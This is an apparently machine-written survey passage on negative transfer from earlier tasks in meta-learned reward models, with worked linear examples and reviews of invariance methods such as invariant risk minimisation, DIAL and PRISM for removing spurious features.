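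### Measuring the effect of earlier tasks

Let $A(\theta, D)$ be the reward that results from adapting the initial parameters $\theta$ to the new task's data $D$, and let $L$ be its loss on a test set from the new task. If $\theta_{\text{old}}$ comes from the earlier tasks and $\theta_{\text{blank}}$ does not, negative transfer means that

$$L\big(A(\theta_{\text{old}}, D)\big) > L\big(A(\theta_{\text{blank}}, D)\big).$$

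A test for negative transfer compares a reward model trained on the earlier tasks with one that was not, and the new data, adaptation procedure and test set must be the same for both. A drop in accuracy from the earlier tasks to the new one is not enough evidence of negative transfer, because the new task may be harder.

The right blank starting point for the comparison depends on the system. For a robot's reward model, it is usually random parameters. For a chatbot's, it is a general language model that has not yet learned from comparisons from other users or languages. Any bias already in that language model, like the leanings Christian and colleagues found in Llama and Gemma, is then present both with and without the earlier tasks, so it doesn't count as negative transfer.

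The linear example shows how a net benefit can hide a spurious feature. The correct weights on success and slowness are (2, 0), meta-training produced (1, 1), and a blank model starts at (0, 0). Suppose the test comparisons vary the two features independently, each with a mean squared difference of 1. The mean squared error in the predicted score difference is then the squared distance between the model's weights and the correct ones. Before adaptation, this is $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$ for the meta-trained model and $2^2 = 4$ for the blank one. The earlier tasks reduced the error, even though they put half of the model's weight on slowness, which should have a weight of 0.

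A different test set can change the result from positive to negative transfer. If the better option is 1 higher on success and 2 lower on slowness, the correct difference in score is 2. The meta-trained model gives −1 and the blank model gives 0, so their squared errors are 9 and 4. An engineer who tests only on comparisons that resemble the earlier tasks is likely to miss this harm.

Negative transfer can also happen without any spurious feature. Suppose that earlier users gave success a weight of 4 and gentleness a weight of 1, while a new user's weights are 1 and 2. Both features matter to everyone, but the squared distance to the new user's weights is 10 from the earlier users' weights and only 5 from zero, so a blank model with zero weights has the better start. Here the earlier tasks regularise the new reward too strongly towards other people's weights. In a neural network, training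 on earlier tasks can also overwrite features that the new task needs.

More adaptation shrinks both the benefit and the harm. If adaptation leaves a fraction $s$ of each weight's initial error, it multiplies both squared errors by $s^2$. In the first test above, the meta-trained model's advantage falls from 2 to 0.70 when $s$ is 0.59, and to 0.03 when $s$ is 0.12. Adaptation does not shrink the error in the weight of a feature that never varies in the new data.

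### Two ways of learning from the same tasks

Xu and colleagues ran the most direct test, using rewards inferred from demonstrations instead of comparisons. They trained on 1,004 walking and carrying tasks in simulated houses, then gave each reward model five demonstrations of a new task and measured how often the best behaviour under the adapted reward succeeded.

The experiment used three starting points: random parameters, ordinary pretraining on all the training tasks, and MAML. The table gives success rates averaged over three runs, for 236 new tasks in the training houses and 173 tasks in new houses.

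| Starting point | Carrying, training houses | Walking, training houses | All, training houses | Carrying, new houses | Walking, new houses | All, new houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.4% | 87.9% | 65.4% | 48.1% | 89.9% | 76.5% |
| Ordinary pretraining | 37.3% | 83.7% | 60.8% | 38.3% | 89.7% | 73.3% |
| MAML | 52.3% | 90.7% | 77.3% | 56.3% | 91.0% | 82.6% |

Ordinary pretraining lowered the overall success rate by 4.6 percentage points in the training houses and 3.2 points in the new ones. MAML raised it by 11.9 and 6.1 points, respectively. Both methods learned from the same earlier tasks, so whether those tasks helped or hurt depended on how the model learned from them.

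In the new houses, ordinary pretraining did nearly all its harm in the carrying tasks, where success fell by almost 10 points. A reward for carrying has to change partway through, leading the agent first to the object and then to its destination, so more of the reward may still need correcting after five demonstrations.

The overall figures for MAML are probably a little too high. With the same mix of carrying and walking tasks as in the other rows, its success rates on the two task types would give about 72% and 80% overall, instead of 77.3% and 82.6%. This would not change the ranking of the three methods. With 236 tasks, chance alone can move a success rate by about 3 points, so the 4.6-point loss would not be very convincing by itself.

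The adaptation procedures also differed. The MAML-trained reward took at most ten plain gradient steps on a new task. The model with random parameters used momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, and Xu and colleagues tuned its number of steps. Some of the difference between these two rows could therefore come from the procedure rather than the starting point.

A second experiment, in the small world seen from above, supports the same ranking. Xu and colleagues measured how much value the agent lost by following the learned reward instead of the true one. Pretraining on all the tasks was again worse than training from scratch, while pretraining on a single task did about as well as training from scratch. With only a few demonstrations, MAML did much better than all three, even when the objects had not appeared in training. Only training from scratch caught up with MAML, once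 it had 20 or more demonstrations.

Meta-learning did not always help. Xu and colleagues also trained two networks that took the demonstrations as input and had to learn how to use them. Both did well in the world where the demonstrations took place but poorly when the same objects were rearranged. Training from scratch worked better than either.

Pretraining on every task may have been worse than pretraining on one because each task had one goal and two obstacles. If the roles were random, any given object was an obstacle twice as often as a goal. A reward that fits all the tasks on average would then tend to penalise objects in general, and the demonstrations would have to reverse this for the new goal. Pretraining on one task would not create this general penalty. Xu and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, the cause was interference, because an object's identity is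 a causal feature in every task and only the sign of its effect on the reward was wrong.

None of this tests for an inherited spurious feature. The preference for dirt over grass, for example, was also correct in the new tasks. Xu and colleagues would have needed new tasks where the terrain no longer mattered to test whether the model still used it.

### The robot and the door handle

Hejna and Sadigh found that earlier tasks helped a lot on average but may have done harm in one case. Their ten training tasks had 25 variations each, with 6,000 artificial comparisons per variation, or 1.5 million in total.

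PEBBLE, the earlier method that had used twenty times as many new comparisons, learns each task without data from other tasks. With only 200 to 2,500 artificial comparisons per task, PEBBLE could not learn a useful policy, while the meta-trained reward led to success rates near 100% on almost all of the six new tasks. PEBBLE needed its original, larger number of comparisons to reach roughly the same level. On three of the tasks, the meta-trained reward did nearly as well with half the reduced number.

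The method reduces only the number of new comparisons. Hejna and Sadigh also needed the 1.5 million earlier ones, which they generated from known reward functions. This is easy in simulation, but it would be much harder if people had to supply the judgements for the earlier tasks too.

As in the simulated houses, the benefit of the earlier tasks depended partly on the learning procedure. In one variant, the reward model started from the same meta-trained parameters but continued from its current state whenever new answers arrived, instead of returning to the shared initialisation. This variant generally did better than PEBBLE but worse than the full method.

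The door-closing task, in which a person answered up to 100 questions about pairs of clips, is the possible case of harm. With human answers, PEBBLE had failed completely to close a window, but it made some progress on the door. Hejna and Sadigh think this is probably because a push is enough to close the door, while their meta-trained reward encouraged grasping the handle. They later cite the door as an example of pretraining regularising a reward too much.

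This explanation is a conjecture based on one expert user and two training runs per method. PEBBLE may have made progress simply because closing the door is easy, even if the earlier tasks had no effect on how the other reward model treated the handle. A direct test would compare that model's scores for two clips, one where the arm pushes the door shut without touching the handle and one where it grasps the handle and leaves the door open. If the second clip scored higher, the model would be rewarding the grasp more than closing the door.

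The new data also differed between the two methods. Both received the same number of answers, but each chose its clips from what its own robot was doing at the time. Giving both methods the same clips and answers would separate the effect of the starting point from that of the clips.

A tendency to handle objects can also be useful. Hejna and Sadigh suggest that this tendency made their robot's clips easier for people to tell apart, because something visible happened in them. The same inherited feature could therefore slow the robot down on the door task and speed it up on tasks that do require grasping.

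Hejna and Sadigh's other tests mostly used new tasks that were close to the old ones. In a running task, for example, the earlier target speeds ranged from 0.25 to 2.75 metres per second, and the new target was 1.5. The meta-trained reward needed about 100 comparisons, while PEBBLE did not get close to the same performance with 1,000. But the new target was in the middle of the training range, which makes the test about as favourable as possible. A target of 5 metres per second would have been a simple way to check whether training from scratch works better far outside that range, as they expect.

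### Users as tasks

For chatbots, the benefits of meta-training on other users are smaller. Cai and colleagues report relative gains of around 1.5% over the best competing method. On new PRISM users, accuracy rose from 64.5% to 65.2%. On a dataset of Reddit summaries with 40 annotators, it rose from 68.6% to 69.6% when training used 100 comparisons per earlier annotator.

These numbers don't show whether the other users' data helped or hurt, because the trained competitors also learned from other users. The closest thing to a control is a version that trained each user's weights separately, without a meta-trained starting point. It reached 63.1% on new PRISM users, below the 64.2% of an ordinary reward model. Adapting to a few comparisons without that starting point was therefore worse than not adapting at all, which looks like overfitting to the new data.

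The missing comparison is with a model that starts from the same pretrained reward model and learns only from the new user's answers. That model would probably do badly on average because it has so few answers to learn from, so negative transfer is unlikely to harm the average user. It is more likely to harm users with unusual preferences.

Chance could explain some or all of the low accuracy (37.9%) for the worst-served tenth of new users, depending on how many test comparisons each user had. If the model had the same 65% chance of getting every comparison right, the lowest tenth of users would average about 37% with ten comparisons each and about 46% with 20. Comparisons from the same conversation are not independent, which increases the effect of chance.

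A better check would be to split each user's test comparisons in two, use one half to find the worst-served users, and measure the model's accuracy for those users on the other half. If bad luck were the only cause, it would return to about 65%. If it stayed below 50%, the model would be applying preferences that these users don't share. Comparing the model with one trained only on these users' own answers would then show whether the other users' data was responsible. To identify a spurious feature, Cai and colleagues would also need pairs of answers that differ in only one attribute, such as length, and new users who are indifferent to it.

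### Languages as tasks

Lin and colleagues compared training with and without earlier tasks on the same amount of new data. Many of their results use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot on preference comparisons without building a separate reward model. They measured over 1,000 prompts how often a judge model preferred the trained chatbot's answers to the untrained chatbot's.

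One result looks like negative transfer. With 8,000 French comparisons, a 7.1-billion-parameter chatbot that had learned only from French won 64.9% of the time. Ordinary pretraining on other languages lowered this to 56.9%, while MAML gave 65.2%. This resembles the pattern in the simulated houses, though here MAML barely improved on French alone.

In the other 11 of the 12 combinations of model size, language and amount of data, ordinary pretraining did better than using the target language alone. With 40,000 French comparisons, it scored 73.7%, ahead of MAML at 71.4% and French alone at 67.4%. If a poor starting point had caused the earlier deficit, more French data should have shrunk it towards zero, but in the simple linear account it would not have turned it into a 6-point gain.

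The 8-point loss is too large to come from the choice of prompts, which gives each win rate a standard error of about 1.6 points. Variation between training runs is a more plausible explanation. In the smaller chatbot, training on French alone gave a win rate of 56.2% with 4,000 comparisons and 54.0% with 40,000, so win rates can change by a few points for reasons unrelated to transfer.

MAML did better than the target language alone in 11 of these 12 comparisons and tied in the other. Lin and colleagues also prove that MAML speeds up adaptation when the inner step size is small enough. Like their theorem about the initialisation, this guarantee relies on comparisons that vary every feature.

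Lin and colleagues did not test for spurious features, and their judge models could fail to reveal one because they learned from the same preference data. To test for one, researchers could ask native speakers to compare answers with the same content but different lengths. They could then check whether the chatbot or reward model trained on other languages favours longer answers more than the one trained on the target language alone.

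### Reward models under changed conditions

Some related work tests reward models on unfamiliar data but doesn't measure negative transfer as defined here. *MetaRM* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses meta-learning but has no earlier tasks. It addresses a problem that arises during reinforcement learning, when a chatbot's answers change until the reward model gives them all nearly the same score. The method is meant to restore the differences between scores without collecting new judgements.

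Each training step first moves the reward model's parameters temporarily in the direction that widens the score gaps between the chatbot's new, unlabelled answers. It then calculates the ordinary preference loss on the original labelled pairs at these temporary parameters, and applies the resulting gradient to the parameters from before the move.

Dou and colleagues alternated this with further training of the chatbot. On prompts about harmlessness, GPT-4 preferred the trained chatbot to the original in 44% of cases after one round, 69% after three and 64% after four. The learned reward kept rising in the fourth round even though GPT-4 preferred the trained chatbot less often, so the reward had become a less reliable guide to quality.

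The unlabelled answers contain no information about what people prefer. If they differ mainly in length, the temporary step widens the gaps between their scores by increasing the weight on length, whether or not length matters. Dou and colleagues argue that the method then learns more from labelled pairs that also help to separate the new answers. In this case, that would strengthen a bias towards length.

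The linear example gives a different result. Suppose the temporary step raises the weight on slowness from 1 to 1.2. For a labelled pair where the better option is also slower, the size of the correction falls from 0.119 to 0.100, because the model is already more confident. For a pair where the better option is faster, it rises from 0.5 to 0.55. The method would then work slightly against slowness, provided the labelled data included some pairs where the better option is faster. A deep network could behave either way. Win rates don't show which, but it could be tested by scoring pairs that differ only in length, before and after each round.

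*Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning* (2024) does use several tasks, and trains a reward at two levels. For each task, the reward determines a policy that balances scoring highly against staying close to that task's usual answers. Meta-training then adjusts the reward so that these policies best fit the preferences recorded in all the tasks. The paper also analyses how fast the algorithm converges, but testing for spurious features would require a new task where people no longer care about a feature that all the training tasks shared.

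In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) test reward models on new preference datasets without adapting the models first. They use weak-to-strong training, in which a small model learns from correct labels and then labels the training data for a larger one. They train on one dataset about helpfulness or harmlessness and test on two others from the same category.

The paper uses "negative transfer" to mean that the larger model is less accurate than the small one on an unfamiliar dataset. With standard training, this happened in one of 24 combinations, where the gap was 0.04 percentage points. But both models were trained on the same earlier dataset and neither was trained on the new one, so the comparison doesn't show whether the earlier dataset did any harm.

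Le and colleagues also found that standard weak-to-strong models scored 1.0 point below models trained on correct labels when tested on their own dataset, and 6.4 points below on other datasets. They attribute only 1.15 of those 6.4 points to the small model's labels. The remaining 5.2 points would have persisted with correct labels, so better labelling of the earlier data would not have removed most of the gap.

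Spurious features could account for part of the negative transfer, but so could real differences in what people wanted, since the datasets have different prompts, writing styles and instructions for annotators. Le and colleagues say their experiments can't separate these causes.

They also propose a remedy called anchoring, which penalises differences between the network's internal activations and those of the original language model. In one setting, anchoring increased the larger model's advantage on an unfamiliar dataset from 1.5 to 8.2 points. Stopping training early raised it to 3.8, and penalising changes in the parameters raised it to 4.2. This fits the idea that training on one preference dataset overwrites features that would be useful on another.

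However, anchoring could also help by limiting how strongly the model learns spurious features from the earlier dataset, so its success does not establish the cause. It also tends to preserve any bias in the original language model. In one combination of model and datasets, with anchoring, the larger model stayed about 2.6 points below the small one, and changing the penalty's strength or the layer it applied to did not fix this.

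### Isolating the spurious feature

Comparing a reward model trained on earlier tasks with one trained without them shows only the net effect of those tasks. Isolating the effect of a spurious feature requires a third model, trained on versions of the earlier tasks in which that feature no longer correlates with preference. All three models then adapt to the same new data in the same way.

In the linear example, the model with no earlier tasks starts with a squared error of 4, and the one trained on the original tasks starts with 2. If the altered tasks vary slowness independently of success, training on them can produce the correct weights, (2, 0), and an error of 0. The earlier tasks could therefore have reduced the error by 4, but the link between slowness and success cut that reduction by 2. The usual comparison would show only the net reduction of 2.

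The altered tasks should match the originals in number, range of goals, and anything else that matters. Otherwise the third model might do better just because its training data was more varied. It also helps to test all three models on pairs of options that differ only in slowness. People in the new task would choose at random between these options, so the correct difference in score is 0. Before adaptation, the model trained on the original tasks gives a difference of 1 and the other two give 0, so this test reveals the error even though the net transfer is positive.

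Xu and colleagues' small world would suit this experiment. Their demonstrators received a penalty of 2 for each grass square and 1 for each dirt square, so they would take nine steps on dirt to avoid five on grass. One set of training tasks could keep these penalties, and another could reverse them in half the tasks. In the new tasks, both surfaces would carry a penalty of 1, so an agent that still took the nine-step route would waste four steps. Counting the wasted steps after one, five and twenty demonstrations would show how quickly the new data corrects the inherited preference for dirt, separately from whatever else the earlier tasks taught the model.

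## Requiring the reward to be invariant across tasks

Suppose people choose the slower option in 90% of comparisons in one training task and 60% in another. If they valued slowness itself equally in both tasks, it should predict their choices about equally well. The gap suggests that slowness is merely correlated with something else that people value. Invariance methods keep only the features whose relation to preference is the same in every training task, so they would drop slowness.

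Most tests of the idea use image classifiers. A few use ordinary reward models for text or rewards learned from demonstrations, but none uses a meta-trained reward.

### Invariant risk minimisation

The best-known method comes from Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. They describe a classifier that learns to recognise cows by the green pasture behind them. If 80% of the cow pictures from one country show pasture and 90% of those from another do, the link between cows and grass is strong but unstable, while the link between cows and their shape is the same in both countries. Researchers usually shuffle data from their sources together, which destroys the information about which links change from one source to another.

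Arjovsky and colleagues split the model into a network $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a final layer $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. In a reward model, $w$ would hold the weights on the features. With $L_t$ for the Bradley-Terry loss on task $t$, the method solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_t L_t(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} L_t(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every task } t.$$

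The condition requires a single set of weights $w$ to be the best one for every task, given the features $\Phi$. If $\Phi$ includes slowness and the tasks need different weights on it, no single $w$ can meet the condition, so $\Phi$ has to leave slowness out.

This problem is hard to solve, because each candidate $\Phi$ requires a separate search for the best weights in every task. The practical version therefore treats the whole reward $r$ as one function and adds a penalty:

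$$\min_r \sum_t \left[ L_t(r) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} L_t(w\,r)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^{2} \right].$$

Here $w$ is a number that multiplies every score. The derivative shows whether scaling all the scores up or down would lower the loss on task $t$. The penalty is zero if a small change of scale would not lower the loss on any task, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the ordinary loss.

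### A worked example

Suppose a reward model uses two features, success and slowness. Success agrees with preference in 75% of comparisons in each of the two training tasks. The model has to infer success from video, which lowers the agreement. Slowness agrees with preference in 90% of comparisons in the first task and 60% in the second. The two features are independent once we know which option people preferred.

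Suppose each feature differs between the options by +1 or −1. By Bayes' rule, the best weight on a feature that agrees with preference in a share $p$ of comparisons is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. This weight is 1.10 for success in both tasks, but for slowness it falls from 2.20 in the first task to 0.41 in the second. Requiring the reward to be invariant across tasks therefore keeps success and drops slowness.

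Ordinary training on the combined data, with equal amounts from each task, gives slowness the same weight as success, 1.10, because slowness agrees with preference in 75% of all comparisons. At these weights, the derivative in the penalty is −0.099 for the first task, where scaling the scores up would lower the loss, and +0.099 for the second, where scaling them down would. The two derivatives cancel in the total loss, so ordinary training stops there, but the penalty squares each one and therefore pushes the reward away from these weights. With a weight of 1.10 on success and 0 on slowness, both derivatives are zero.

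A simpler alternative is to minimise the loss on the worst task, $\max_t L_t(r)$. In this example, the second task always has the higher loss near the solution, so worst-task training ends at that task's best weights, (1.10, 0.41). This reduces the weight on slowness but doesn't remove it. The table shows the average loss per comparison, including on a new task where slowness agrees with preference only 10% of the time. Guessing would give a loss of 0.69.

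| Training method | Weights (success, slowness) | First task | Second task | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (1.10, 1.10) | 0.34 | 0.59 | 1.01 |
| Worst task | (1.10, 0.41) | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Invariant | (1.10, 0) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Arjovsky and colleagues prove a general form of this result. Under mild conditions, the solution to worst-task training is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the task losses. The method sets how much each task counts, but it does not favor stable features. It can protect against new mixtures of the training tasks, but not against a task where the correlation reverses. Cai and colleagues give extra weight to hard-to-learn users, which probably has the same limitation.

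The invariant reward does worse than the ordinary one on the training tasks, with an average loss of 0.56 compared with 0.46. If the new task resembles the training tasks, an engineer would do better to keep slowness in the reward.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested their method on images with a similar structure. They coloured handwritten digits red or green and trained a classifier to tell low digits from high ones. The digit's shape agreed with the label 75% of the time. The colour agreed 80% and 90% of the time in the two training sets, but only 10% of the time in the test set. With ordinary training, the classifier's accuracy was 87.4% on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set. With invariant risk minimisation, it was 70.8% on the training sets and 66.9% on the test set, not far below the 73.0% test accuracy of a classifier trained on grey digits.

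Now suppose slowness agrees with preference in 90% of comparisons in both training tasks. Its best weight is then 2.20 in both, so it passes the invariance test. Training also favors keeping it, because adding slowness lowers the loss from 0.56 to 0.28. This is a serious limitation, because meta-training is most likely to store features whose link to preference is the same in every training task. Invariance can help only when the training tasks vary a feature's link to preference.

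### Treating experts as interventions

Ovinnikov and colleagues applied the method to rewards inferred from expert demonstrations. The experts preferred different ways of doing the same task, and the researchers treated these differences as interventions on a shared process that generates demonstrations. Each expert therefore provided a separate environment for the invariance test.

Their causal diagram of one step of behaviour includes the current state, the action, the next state, a label for whether the step is optimal, and a variable $E$ for the expert. They want to prevent the reward from using any non-causal path between $E$ and the optimality label. One such path opens through a collider, a common effect of two variables. A robot might enter a corridor because its expert likes corridors or because the corridor is a good route. These reasons may be unrelated in general, but if the robot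 enters a corridor that its expert dislikes, the corridor is more likely to be a good route. Looking only at visited states therefore creates a correlation between the expert and optimality.

Ovinnikov and colleagues describe two more ways this can happen. If the optimality of one step influences the next state, the next state is itself a collider. If the reward depends only on states, the unobserved action can also connect the expert to the optimality label.

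For a maximum-entropy reward, their penalty has a simple form. Let $\varphi$ be the learned features of a course of behaviour. The penalty for expert $e$ is

$$\big\| \mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations of } e}[\varphi] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{reward's own predictions}}[\varphi] \big\|^2.$$

The same reward has to predict the average features of each expert's behaviour, not just the average over all experts. If the experts take different routes, a reward that uses features recording the route cannot do this. The penalty therefore favours features the experts share, such as progress towards the goal.

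The first experiments used simulated grids. In one, three groups of experts travelled from the bottom left corner to the top right by different routes. Most demonstrations followed one route, and very few followed the third. Ordinary training gave a reward that fitted the demonstrations too closely, and a standard penalty on large weights didn't fix this. With the invariance penalty, the reward reflected all three routes, and a stronger penalty improved it further. In a second grid, five groups moved sideways towards a goal, and the reward learned with the penalty increased in that direction. Ovinnikov and colleagues judged these results by comparing maps of the rewards, which shows the penalty's effect but doesn't measure how much it helps.

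They then learned rewards for five simulated walking robots from ten demonstrations each. They trained new policies from scratch on these rewards after changing the robots' body mass, joint range or motor range, or the ground friction. In the published results for changed body mass, the invariance penalty gave a higher average true reward than either ordinary training or a penalty that smooths the reward in 14 of the 15 combinations of robot and reward-learning algorithm. For a two-legged walker with one of the three algorithms, the averages were 4,163 with the invariance penalty, 3,388 with smoothing and −3 with neither.

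These results are encouraging, but some of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The researchers also chose the penalty's strength separately for each robot, and they describe the method's dependence on this choice as its main limitation. An engineer facing a new task would not know which strength to choose. The demonstrations came from trained policies with random noise added to their actions, which only weakly imitates experts who want different things. The experiment shows that rewards can transfer better to changed physics, but it doesn't test whether they still depend on a feature that people in a new task don't care about.

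### Two methods for text

An engineer training a reward model for a chatbot may have plenty of comparisons in English and none in Korean. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) proposes DIAL, a method that uses labelled comparisons from a source such as English and unlabelled text from a target such as Korean. A language model turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding. One added component, the critic, learns to tell source embeddings from target embeddings, while the language model learns to make them harder to tell apart. A second added component learns the reward from the source comparisons.

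Wu and Choudhury compared DIAL with an ordinary reward model trained on the source alone. They tested it in four settings:

| Transfer | Source only | DIAL |
|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 0.621 accuracy | 0.661 accuracy |
| Formal text to internet text with errors | 0.671 accuracy | 0.703 accuracy |
| Ten labelled examples to the full dataset | 0.845 accuracy | 0.920 accuracy |
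| Short arguments to full student essays | 0.508 correlation | 0.556 correlation |

The language gain is averaged over three languages and three subjects, and DIAL beat the source-only model in eight of the nine combinations. On essays, a simpler method that also trains the model to write the preferred source answers scored slightly higher than DIAL, at 0.562. A reward model trained on labelled essays reached 0.855, so training on unlabelled essays closed little of the gap.

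They also tested a spurious feature directly. Each question listed five foods, four from one category and one from another, and the correct answer was the odd one out. If the four were always fruits in the source data, a reward for "not fruit" would work perfectly there and fail when the four were vegetables. The ordinary reward model often did no better than guessing on the new category, while DIAL generalised. The test closely resembles the problem of an inherited feature, but it was small and artificial, with only 100 items and no adaptation to new comparisons.

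DIAL makes the features themselves look alike in both domains, without testing whether a feature's relation to preference is stable. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that this can enforce the wrong invariance. If Korean answers in the data are worse on average than English ones, the critic can use quality to tell them apart, so training pushes the language model to hide quality. Matching can also pair the wrong things. Wu and Choudhury note that if the source task is to find a vegetable among fruits and the target task is to find a fruit among vegetables, DIAL could align fruits with vegetables and still learn "not fruit". They suggest using more varied target data.

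An engineer who already suspects particular features can target them directly. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, do this with a method called PRISM, which has no connection to the PRISM dataset of chatbot preferences. They measure features such as length and variety of vocabulary with simple rules, and ask GPT-4o to rate others, such as flattery. The loss for a chosen answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$ is

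$$-\log \sigma\big(r(y^+) - r(y^-) - \lambda_1 K(y^+, y^-)\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \operatorname{corr}(r, f_j)^2.$$

The kernel $K$ is close to 1 when the two answers have similar values of the suspect features $f_j$ and close to 0 when they differ. It therefore widens the required gap between the scores of similar answers, which the model can produce only by using some other difference between them. The last term penalises any correlation between the reward and a suspect feature. This penalty probably matters more than the kernel, which increases the correction on a tied pair by only about 5% at the largest setting tested, $\lambda_1 = 0.1$.

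With the same language model, PRISM scored 87.8 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 83.6 for ordinary Bradley-Terry training. On RM-Bench, a test with misleading differences in style, it had the best average of 13 models, at 71.0. But reliance on style was still a problem. On the hard pairs, where style favours the worse answer, PRISM's accuracy was 46.9%, below both guessing and the best competitor's 53.0%.

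Removing a reward's correlation with a feature is also different from removing the feature's causal effect on the reward. Suppose quality and length each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, because better answers tend to be longer. A reward equal to quality is then correlated with length even though it does not depend on length. The reward "quality minus half of length" has no correlation with length, but it gives a longer answer a lower score than a shorter one of the same quality. Ye and colleagues use a soft penalty, so this effect may be smaller in their case. They also list creativity and helpfulness among the features they extract, and many users would want a reward to favour both.

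### The number of training tasks

In the worked example, two tasks were enough to reveal one spurious feature. With more spurious features, a model can combine them into something that looks stable. Suppose the better clip is ahead on average by 2 units of slowness and 1 unit of smoothness in the first task, and by 1 and 2 units in the second. Its lead on each feature changes between tasks, but its lead on their sum is 3 in both. If the two features vary independently around these averages by the same amount, the sum passes the invariance test. It would fail if we added a third task where the better clip is ahead by 1 unit on each feature.

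In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) prove a general version for a model in which the features are normally distributed and the input is a linear mixture of them. Invariant risk minimisation recovers the right predictor if there are more training tasks than spurious dimensions. Otherwise it relies on spurious features, and some predictor that uses only spurious features has a lower training loss than the right one.

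They also prove that a non-linear predictor can nearly minimise the penalised loss and behave almost exactly like the right one on the training tasks, yet behave like an ordinary model on a new task that is different enough. If the spurious correlations reverse on that task, its accuracy is close to zero. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that this construction needs training tasks with very little overlap, so that the model can memorise which task it is in. Robot tasks that share a room and an arm may overlap too much for the construction to apply, but tasks in different languages may not.

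The linear result gives a worst case, and Arjovsky and colleagues found that two environments were often enough in their experiments. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) reduces the requirement for a related method by using several classes of label. With $d$ spurious dimensions and $k$ classes, the method needs $\lceil d/k \rceil + 1$ environments. For 100 spurious dimensions and ten classes, that is 11 instead of 101. This doesn't seem to help with comparisons. Swapping the two options turns one answer into the other, so the second answer adds no new information.

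The ten tasks in Hejna and Sadigh's robot experiments are few by this standard, even with 25 variations of each. The 1,004 tasks in Xu and colleagues' simulated houses are more promising, but only if the spurious features vary across them. Tasks that all share a preference for dirt paths would test that preference no better than a single task would.

An engineer could try to create more environments by dividing the data, but a random split doesn't work because both halves contain the same correlations. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes a method called ZIN that uses extra information about each example to learn how to divide the data. For preferences, this information could be when a judgement was made or who wrote the answer. But Arjovsky and colleagues caution that dividing data by an arbitrary variable can itself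 create spurious correlations.

### Weaknesses of the practical penalty

Even with enough tasks, the practical penalty can accept the wrong reward, because it tests only whether rescaling all the scores would help, not whether the weights are the best possible. Kamath and colleagues show this in a model with two yes-or-no features, much like the worked example. The causal feature agrees with the label 90% of the time, and the spurious one agrees 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. In a test where the spurious feature agrees only 10% of the time, the practical version does worse than ordinary training, with a squared-error loss of 0.38 compared with 0.28. The full invariant method has a loss of 0.18.

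The same failure can affect a Bradley-Terry reward. Suppose success agrees with preference in 95% of comparisons in both training tasks, while slowness agrees in 90% in one and 80% in the other. The correct invariant weights on success and slowness are (2.94, 0). But the penalty is also zero for the weights (2.94, 2.04), in these two tasks and in any other where success agrees 95% of the time, so adding more such tasks would not rule them out. These weights may make the reward too confident on some pairs and not confident enough on others, but the two errors balance, so rescaling the reward doesn't help. The method selects these weights over the correct ones because their training loss is lower. In a new task where slowness agrees only 10% of the time, their loss is 0.52, compared with 0.44 for ordinary training and 0.20 for the correct weights.

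*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022), which was designed for cases like Kamath and colleagues' example, adds a second penalty, on differences between the tasks' losses. This also works here, because the wrong weights give losses of 0.12 and 0.17 in the two training tasks, while the correct ones give 0.20 in both. A strong enough penalty would therefore favour the correct weights.

This remedy is less reliable with human judgements, because some groups of raters make more mistakes than others. In the first worked example, if raters in one task accidentally reverse one answer in ten, the best weight on success falls from 1.10 to 0.85 for that task. Success then looks unstable, although people care about it equally in both tasks. With squared error, by contrast, extra noise in the target leaves the best weights unchanged.

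Small samples have a similar effect. Kamath and colleagues warn that the method is very sensitive to sampling, because a relation that is the same in two populations will look different in two samples. With 20 comparisons from each user, a feature that truly agrees with preference 75% of the time has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Two users could easily give estimates of 65% and 85%, which correspond to best weights of 0.62 and 1.73. Treating each chatbot user as a separate environment would therefore make many causal features look spurious. Grouping users would give better estimates, but the groups must still differ in the correlations that the engineer wants to expose.

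### Comparison with well-tuned ordinary training

A more practical objection is that invariance methods have rarely beaten ordinary training in fair comparisons. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced DomainBed, a benchmark that trains classifiers on several image collections and tests them on a different one. Under the same conditions, no method beat ordinary training by a significant margin. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) reported average accuracies on six DomainBed datasets of 70.9% for ordinary training, 70.6% for invariant risk minimisation and 70.1% for a form of worst-task training. *ERM++* (2023) tuned ordinary training further and reported better results than all the recent methods in its comparison.

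These datasets may have been a poor test of the idea. They change things like artistic style or camera location, and nobody knows how much of the resulting error comes from spurious features. If the causal features are also harder to recognise in the new pictures, removing the spurious ones won't help much. Invariant risk minimisation did far better than ordinary training on Arjovsky and colleagues' coloured digits, where the correlation between colour and label reversed but the shapes stayed the same.

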